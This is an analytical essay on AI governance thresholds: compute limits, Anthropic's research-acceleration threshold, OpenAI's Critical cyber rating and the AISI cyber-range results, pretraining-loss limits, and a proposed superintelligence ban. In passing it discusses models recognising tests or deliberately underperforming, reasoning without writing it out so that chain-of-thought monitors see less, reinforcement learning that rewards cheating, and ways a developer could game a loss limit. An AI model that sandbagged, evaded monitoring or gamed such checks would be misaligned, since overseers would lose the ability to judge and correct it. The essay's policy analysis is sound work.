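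The filter defence is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines them further and the mistake goes unnoticed. Such misses could be common. Mertens and colleagues found that, among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. An efficient model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could therefore match an inefficient one trained with 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but SB 53 would cover only the inefficient one.

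A lower threshold would miss fewer models and last longer. If a capability first appears at 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and efficiency rises sixfold a year, the compute needed for it falls below California's threshold after about seven months and below Europe's after about 23. The extra 16 months or so could give regulators time to study the first models with the capability and warn others, which may be enough for a law meant to provide early warning.

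To keep covering the capability after that, lawmakers would have to divide the threshold by six every year. Starting from 10<sup>26</sup>, it would fall below 10<sup>23</sup> in four years, to about a tenth of the compute used to train Llama 2 70B in 2023. On the same assumptions about chips, a training run of that size costs roughly $100,000, which many universities and small companies could afford.

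## What happened to developers' own capability thresholds?

Rule-makers could test for dangerous abilities directly instead of lowering a compute threshold every year. AI companies have tried this since September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is similar. In each, the company names abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, tests its models for them, and promises stronger safeguards for models that have them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, frameworks like these served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Any weakness in the companies' thresholds could therefore end up in law.

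### How the frameworks work

Anthropic's original policy matched each capability level with a set of safeguards and committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026. Its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay its work if necessary when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

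Several of the thresholds already measure impact. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only a few hundred. It compares the team with one that has only the best AI of 2023, so it measures how much an attacker gains from a fixed starting point.

OpenAI's framework has two levels for each kind of danger. The 2025 version defined a "High" cybersecurity model as one that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a "Critical" model as one that can find new security flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems", with no human directing each stage. Models at this level need stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

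Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to defining advanced AI by its effect on state power. It covers fields where fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", including energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for the ability to automate AI research, partly because this is easier to assess.

A model would cross this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. "Dramatic acceleration" of AI progress would also count. Anthropic uses that term when "we observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

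Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that each year developers normally use three times as much compute as the year before and get three times as much out of each unit. Together these multiply "effective" compute by nine each year, or by 81 over two years. Doubling the rate would therefore require an 81-fold increase in one year, rather than an 18-fold increase.

### How Anthropic's research threshold changed

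Anthropic has changed what it looks for several times since 2023.

| Date | What would have crossed the threshold |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI that can copy itself and adapt without human help |
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development; copying itself now only prompts further tests |
| March 2025 | Two levels: AI that fully automates entry-level AI research, and AI that dramatically accelerates progress |
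| February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, with a clarification that it refers to AI capabilities and not to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | A doubling of progress; AI that only keeps progress from slowing does not count |

The tests have changed as well. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold safety buffer between the models the company tested and the ones it worried about. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one field had not been explicitly designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods couldn't confidently predict one. It replaced the requirement with informal estimates. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because its best tests changed too often to fix in a policy, and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold.

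By February 2026 that argument was getting harder to make. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate entry-level research, but it said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. Critics had already complained about this kind of evidence. On LessWrong, wunan quoted one who observed that an Anthropic model had nearly saturated all its research tests, while its heaviest users reported that it typically doubled their output. wunan doubted the users' estimates because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

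METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published that month, which rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR agreed with that conclusion, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

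The July revision dealt with a subtler problem, which was how to judge whether AI had doubled the rate of progress. Suppose AI capabilities have never risen by more than 10 points a year on some scale, and would now rise by only 5 without help from AI because good ideas have become scarce. If AI research tools keep the rate at 10, they have doubled it compared with the rate without them. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because progress might then continue at the same pace indefinitely, and the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. Anthropic conceded in the July changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

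That choice makes sense for detecting a runaway process but is less suitable for measuring a shift in state power. A rival without those research tools would gain only 5 points a year, so the country with them would pull further ahead every year while staying below the threshold.

### Did progress double?

In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

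The estimate is far too uncertain for a difference of 0.03 to be meaningful, yet because of that difference, the public version reported the result as below the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which was supposed to be an early warning.

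METR's larger study came out on the same day in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Most of the staff involved judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

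The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' are.

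Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that one was an unusually large step and that the underlying pace hadn't changed. Data from unreleased models make that much harder to argue, but outsiders can't test those models.

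All these figures also depend on what counts as normal progress. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's February wording referred to 2018–2024, and its current policy uses the fastest sustained progress over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. The first of these models appeared in late 2024, during METR's baseline period, so an earlier baseline would probably show slower progress and make the recent acceleration look larger.

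The policy requires a second comparison, with the progress Anthropic would have expected without AI's help. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.18, so AI raised it by a factor of about 1.6. On this simple calculation, progress hadn't yet doubled by either comparison. But METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the same study and Anthropic's policy and thought the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

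Readers can't settle the matter from the published study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a real concern, since competitors could use a better training method if it were published. But it also means that the company has more reason to withhold evidence when that evidence is better at showing fast progress. METR could at least disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what they covered.

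While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in a regulatory filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had. According to the amended filing, quoted in Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic based the decision "on what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress instead of on observations of current models. According to a document about Claude Mythos 5.2 dated November 9, Anthropic didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner explains that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the research is heading.

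Acting on expectations lets a company respond sooner. If the rate of progress is about to double, a company that waits for a year of clear data will make two years' progress while it waits. But nobody outside the company can check a forecast based on unpublished data. Anthropic had set a numerical threshold, but it decided the matter by its own judgement about the future.

The announcement may not have changed much in practice. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. Read literally, the policy would not require a review yet if the company expects only a future model to cross it. Meeting the threshold also does not automatically trigger a pause. Anthropic's planned safeguards for this level include better security research, detailed logs of its AI development and systematic checks of its models'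 behaviour. Some of that work had started months earlier.

### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level

OpenAI reached its highest level much more quickly. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of internal tests, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. On September 1 it concluded that Astra met the threshold. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber use. A "Critical" rating therefore didn't by itself prevent a model's release.

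Whether Astra deserved the rating depends partly on how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be. The security company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware as well as on simulated attacks. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra a 39% success rate on "Hard" challenges, against 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. The difficulty labels don't fit the models very well, since Astra did worse on "Medium" challenges, solving only 30%. A sceptic could cite the "Elite" result against the rating and someone at OpenAI could cite the "Hard" result for it, and the wording of the threshold doesn't settle which matters more.

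The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then provided evidence from outside the company. It tests AI models' hacking skills on "cyber ranges", which are practice computer networks. One of its earlier ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. In spring 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

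AISI built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building it. Ranges usually contain planted weaknesses for an attacker to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes a network whose design had been through a security review and which had no intentional route in, so a model would have to find one the builders didn't know about.

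GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of the model, took over the network in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, and AISI put its median cost at $168. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this network is probably higher. Its success rate on other networks can't be inferred from this result.

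Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer". The success rate went from zero to 100% within one generation of OpenAI's models. It therefore distinguishes GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, but not GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, and it can't show any further improvement, though speed and cost would still provide some information.

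Developers are running out of useful tests of research ability in the same way. In 2024 Anthropic was testing models on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and by 2026 METR's time-horizon estimates had exceeded the range in which they are reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Building a new test takes months, and developers may release a stronger model in that time.

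A finding that a model is below a threshold is also weaker if the model can recognise tests or deliberately underperform, because its score may not reflect what it would do outside the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### Would it work against a military network?

The models had several advantages on Zero Energy that a real attacker might lack. AISI turned off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error also gave them a head start. An ordinary OpenAI customer would have to get around the safeguards, but a government that stole the model or had authority over its developer might not have to.

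The absence of defenders matters more for military use. AISI said its earlier ranges had no people or software looking for intruders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had no defenders either, so a model could try one noisy approach after another until something worked.

A rough calculation shows how much defenders could affect whether an attack goes unnoticed. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like the one in The Last Ones, and defenders have the same independent chance of noticing each step. If that chance is 1%, about 72% of attacks go unnoticed. If it is 5%, about 19% do, and if it is 10%, only about 3% do. The real figures could be very different, because a skilled attacker would avoid the steps most likely to raise an alarm and a skilled defender would watch the most important machines most closely.

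Even 19% would be excellent for a criminal, who has thousands of companies to choose from. At $168 an attempt, each unnoticed attack would cost less than $900 on average. A military planner, however, usually wants one particular network, such as the one that controls an enemy's air defences. A failed attempt may alert the enemy, who can then remove the intruder and repair the flaw. The planner may also need access to last for months, until a war starts, whereas the models on the range needed only to get in once.

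The test is therefore strong evidence that AI can cheaply attack ordinary organisations that have nobody watching for intruders, including many that a state depends on in wartime. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The test is weaker evidence about defended military networks, and the simplest way to improve that evidence would be to repeat the test against a competent security team.

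### Is rewriting a threshold a failure?

Developers would reply that frameworks are meant to let them revise thresholds as evidence comes in. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and some of its changes support that view. In 2023 it treated an AI's ability to copy itself as a reason for stronger safeguards, but a year later it concluded that the ability didn't need them at the level it had first considered. Keeping the old threshold would have meant spending effort on the wrong danger. Anthropic has also tightened some procedures, for instance by letting the trust that helps govern the company demand an outside review of a risk report.

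Anthropic revised the threshold's wording in July but still declared it met in November, while it was trying to attract investors. That also counts against the most cynical explanation, that the company rewrites a threshold whenever a model gets close. However, the declaration was easier to make because the policy didn't require a pause.

The same company writes the threshold, holds most of the evidence about whether a model has crossed it, and bears the burden if one has. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. So outsiders can't easily tell whether a company revised a threshold because it learned something or because it found the old wording inconvenient.

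Even clarifying a threshold's wording can decide whether it has been met. In April 2026 Anthropic explained that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities, not to its researchers' productivity, and described the change as minor. Kwa (2026), of METR, later examined the implications of Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Research needn't have grown as much as code, but if the code was as good as before, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output.

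Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. If Kwa is right, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold by the summer under the reading it had ruled out in April. Anthropic had a good reason to rule it out, since doubling what researchers produce doesn't necessarily double how fast AI improves. But a regulator that had adopted the February wording would have had to choose between the two readings, and its choice could have moved the date of the warning by several months.

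## Could a limit on pretraining loss work better?

Companies have had to judge their own capability thresholds, and their tests keep becoming too easy. Pretraining loss looks like an attractive alternative because developers get it as a by-product of training, without spending months building a new test. A loss limit also still works when training becomes more efficient. A developer that finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute can stay under a compute threshold, but the model's loss is unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, thought loss was a much better basis for limits than compute for this reason.

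### How to calculate it

In pretraining, a model reads text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

loss = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / N

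Perplexity is e<sup>loss</sup>, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

Suppose a text begins "She drank her" and continues "coffee with milk", and each word is one token. A model gives "coffee" a probability of 1/4, "with" 1/8 and "milk" 1/2. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.39, 2.08 and 0.69. The loss is their average, 1.39, and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had given equal probabilities to four possible words each time. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

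Lower pretraining loss means a better model, so a limit on loss is a minimum that a developer's models may not go below.

### The "common limits" proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what makes AI intelligent comes from training a model to compress a huge amount of text. Compressing text and predicting it are mathematically equivalent. The best possible code uses about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits for a token with probability *p*, so the three words in the example take 2, 3 and 1 bits. A better predictor needs fewer bits. The link with intelligence is clearest in software, where predicting the last line of a program often requires working out what the program does.

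*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (David Manheim, 2026) quotes in full a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, or a perplexity of about 2. GPT-4o's perplexity was about 2.5 in 2024. Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress, which gives no particular reason to expect a change at 0.7 instead of 0.75. He admits, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that developers may not be testing for them.

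He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them. He also wants a first limit that developers won't cross until they have achieved something specific, such as replacing today's main way of monitoring models, which relies on reading a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts).

Pachocki has another reason to connect the limit to monitoring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), he and colleagues at OpenAI found that models with lower loss were better at reasoning without writing anything out. A model that can plan a harmful action this way leaves less for a monitor to read. The study used imperfect proxies for how easy models are to monitor, but it gives some support for a loss limit even if nobody knows which new abilities to expect.

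Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI soon put the idea more broadly in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a commentary, Downes (2026) quotes its call for "evolving limits" and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. Downes considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh on Pachocki's version, which at least names a quantity and a range. But a limit that can keep moving only restrains anyone if the conditions for moving it are hard to meet.

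### Seven times faster

To support the proposal, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5 (2022). It measured them all on the same code, taken from its own codebase and kept out of their training data. In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. They found an acceleration they call very striking: loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

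The difference greatly affects when models would reach Pachocki's range. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876. Getting from there to 0.70 would take eight years at the old rate and less than 14 months at the new one.

But the new rate comes from less than a year of data. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. One possible reason is that newer models train on more code, so they would improve faster on a test made of code than on other text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, but notes that OpenAI says it used little test data. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* also provides some evidence from open models. It measured loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the three moved closely together.

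Even if the acceleration is real, it doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, mostly through training done after pretraining. The slow part of the curve therefore understates how fast ability was rising, which makes the change in early 2026 look more dramatic than it was. Raschka wants the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the recent fall in loss came from larger training runs rather than better methods.

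### What later training adds

Kaplan agrees that developers need shared measures, and in response published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. But each company measured loss on its own code, so readers can compare only the slopes of the two curves, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article.

Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning. His figures, given in the summary, use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and added many of its own benchmarks, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

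| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 were early reasoning models. In the table, o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with no measurable difference in loss. A limit of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the strongest model in the table.

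These figures are good evidence that a loss limit alone would miss a lot, but they don't show that loss is unimportant. GPT-4.5 came out without the reasoning training that o3 had, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining loss. A rule-maker needs to know how fast models would improve if their loss stayed fixed while work on everything else continued.

Ivanov estimated this for 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using pretraining loss and release date to predict each model's score on Epoch's public index. Ivanov adjusted the losses to make them comparable between models that split text differently. With loss held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved.

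If the same held for the leading companies, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress, so that a gain of 20 points would take about three years instead of one and a half. Ivanov isn't sure this would hold, especially once a limit was in force. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would move money and researchers into later training, and might speed up progress there. Or later training might bring smaller and smaller gains without a better model to start from.

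The estimate also means that a fixed loss limit would go out of date, as a fixed compute threshold does. Models with a loss just above the limit would be more capable every year, so rule-makers would have to keep raising the minimum loss to hold capability steady. Pachocki instead expects to lower it as safeguards improve.

Kaplan also worries, in oaoage's summary, that a limit would push development towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever gets a task done, so a model can learn to cheat if cheating works. Pachocki's own study also found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write in their chain of thought, so a loss limit meant to protect monitoring could weaken it.

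### Can companies measure it in the same way?

Companies split text into tokens differently. Manheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 900 for each. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the first model's loss is 0.90 and the second's is 0.69, which is inside the range that worries Pachocki.

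Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. OpenAI employees quickly replied that the adjustment was easy and that they weren't making a detailed proposal. Manheim still thought a company seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair. The adjustment also requires everyone to use the same text, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a reasonable third party could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

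Deliberate manipulation is a bigger problem. Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to the next token whenever that token contained a Z, so its loss would be infinite, though it could be extremely capable in every other way.

An auditor would spot that at once, but a company near the limit would need only a small change. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.68 and the limit is 0.70. If the developer makes the model's probabilities 3,000 times too low on one token in every 200, the loss on each of those tokens rises by about 8. This adds 0.04 to the average, so the reported loss is 0.72. The developer could undo the damage with later training.

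To catch this, Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities appear. Some cases would still be hard to judge, because a company might have good reasons to change its tokens or train its model to predict several tokens at once, and either could raise its measured loss. In the comments on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman called the measure easy to game. Manheim replied that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, though he agreed that intentional sabotage would be trivial. A limit on loss therefore needs auditors with deep access to each company, which makes it less simple than it appears.

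### Progress held back by a limit

Larsen and colleagues also object that a limit on models doesn't stop research. Companies would keep discovering better training methods that they weren't yet allowed to use fully. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a company that obeyed the limit for two years could start its next run with methods 36 times as efficient. Once the limit was relaxed, or one company broke it, ability could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. Thieves could also take the unused methods and give them to somebody who had never agreed to the limit.

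Stein-Perlman thinks this makes limits on model ability a fundamentally bad way to slow AI. He would also restrict research, and he prefers caps on computing power or delays before companies can use new models. But Larsen and colleagues point out that caps on computing power have a similar weakness, because companies could switch the chips back to AI research when the cap ended.

They also suspect that existing models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build even smarter systems without anyone crossing the loss limit. For anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, this gap is more serious than manipulation, because a company could fully obey the rule and still set off what the rule was meant to delay.

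Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, though they prefer others. A delay gives safety researchers more time, and it does net harm only if the later jump is bad enough to outweigh that benefit. Governments or companies might also keep the limit for good, or lift it so gradually that there is no sudden jump. Negotiators could amend the rule if companies found loopholes, and could extend it to later stages of training once a standard existed. The version Larsen and colleagues prefer would also limit progress in pretraining methods.

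The value of a loss limit depends largely on whether developers really would extend it to later training. If it made limits on later training easier to agree on, its omissions would matter less. If companies and governments treated it as the whole solution, they would have restricted only pretraining, which appears from Ivanov's figures to account for about half of progress. Larsen and colleagues expect the benefits of having a standard to outweigh this risk, but Pachocki didn't say who would judge disputes under it.

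### What does a loss value say about state power?

A government could infer very little about a model's abilities directly from its pretraining loss. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a remark Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. In hindsight, we can see that GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, but a government couldn't have determined from that figure alone whether the model could break into a network or design a sensor.

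The loss is an average over tokens, so it is especially poor at detecting rare abilities. Suppose one token in a million depends on understanding how submarines distort magnetic fields, and a new model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 10% to 90%. That might be an important advance in military science, but it would lower the average loss by only about 0.000002. On a dataset made entirely of one company's software, the improvement might not appear at all.

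Pachocki acknowledges several of these limitations. According to Larsen and colleagues, the challenges he lists include the lack of connection with practical evaluations, comparing companies, accounting for later training, and not knowing the lowest possible loss. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero. A model at 0.70 would have little left to gain from better prediction if the lowest possible loss were 0.65, but it could have a great deal left to gain if the lowest were 0.40.

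A limit can still be useful when nobody knows what lies beyond it. If better prediction tends to bring surprises, it makes sense to stop and test before going much further. The argument is weaker if surprises mostly come from something other than better prediction, as the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 did. It is stronger for monitoring, where Pachocki's study found a connection with loss itself. That connection gives developers a reason to use a loss limit to protect their ability to oversee AI, but it is much less useful for judging how far one country's model would shift the balance of power.

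The limit's lack of military meaning could even help negotiators, because two governments could agree on 0.70 without first agreeing on what a model could do to a rival's submarines. But neither would know what it was giving up by accepting the limit, and a government that thought it was behind might refuse for that reason. One that thought it was ahead might refuse because it couldn't tell how much a rival could still gain from later training while obeying the limit.

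Kaplan's alternative combines measures of overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to share such data with OpenAI and others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes related measures, including how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. These measures track the dangers that a limit is meant to control more closely, and they can reflect gains from later training. But they require some of the judgement that a single loss figure seemed to avoid, because somebody has to decide how to divide credit for a discovery between the AI that ran the experiments and the person who asked for them.

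## Can a law or contract name AGI or superintelligence?

A legislature could define "superintelligence" in words and ban it directly, rather than rely on training compute, test scores or pretraining loss as proxies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried this in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. By then, OpenAI and Microsoft had spent years under a contract in which a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

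Vagueness is a problem for both texts. A vague word clearly covers some cases and clearly excludes others, but it also has borderline cases that more facts won't settle. For example, you can know exactly how many hairs a man has and still not know whether to call him bald.

### What the bill would ban

A bill from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban developing or deploying artificial superintelligence in the United States. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second covers any system that could plan and bring about humanity's disempowerment, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

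The wording seems to have changed by the time they introduced the bill on September 23. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first part of the introduced definition as covering a system that *beats* human performance in *most* domains or tasks. A model might beat people at 45 tasks out of 100, tie with them at 20 and lose at 35. It would match or exceed them at 65, arguably a broad range, but it wouldn't beat them at most.

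The bill would also pause work on "advanced AI", defined as AI trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations of compute, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent and wouldn't depend on compute.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution. The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, but that it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

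### Is GPT-6 Astra a superintelligence?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, the day that Sanders and Casar announced their plan, so it makes a convenient test case.

Neither wording of the first part specifies which humans to compare an AI with. Astra probably matches an ordinary adult at a broad range of written tasks, and far exceeds one at many of them. It compares less well with experts. Epoch AI would have rejected or returned its work on every task in the trial described earlier. So Astra is arguably a superintelligence compared with an average person on short questions, but not compared with a good professional on whole projects.

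The word "most" adds a counting problem, because nobody has a complete list of domains and tasks. A prosecution expert could divide mathematics into fifty tasks and count running a meeting as one, while a defence expert could do the reverse.

Without the phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit", a developer could train a superintelligent model, teach it to refuse hard questions and claim that it wasn't superintelligent. But the phrase doesn't specify who must find the change easy, or how much money or other resources it may take. OpenAI's early reasoning models improved on GPT-4o through later training that was difficult to develop but much easier to repeat once others knew it worked. So a model that was legal when its developer released it could count as a superintelligence two years later because somebody published a better way to train it further. A drafter could set a limit, such as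 changes that use less than 1% of the original training compute, but that limit would again be a proxy, with all the usual problems.

The second part is a test of power. Nothing known about Astra suggests that it could disempower humanity, but the word "undermining" makes the test harder to apply. On the natural reading, undermining the US government is one example of how a system might disempower humanity, so it counts only if the result is as drastic as that. A prosecutor could argue instead that the ability to undermine the government is enough by itself. Astra took over a hardened practice network in every run it completed, so there is at least a respectable case that it could undermine a poorly defended federal agency.

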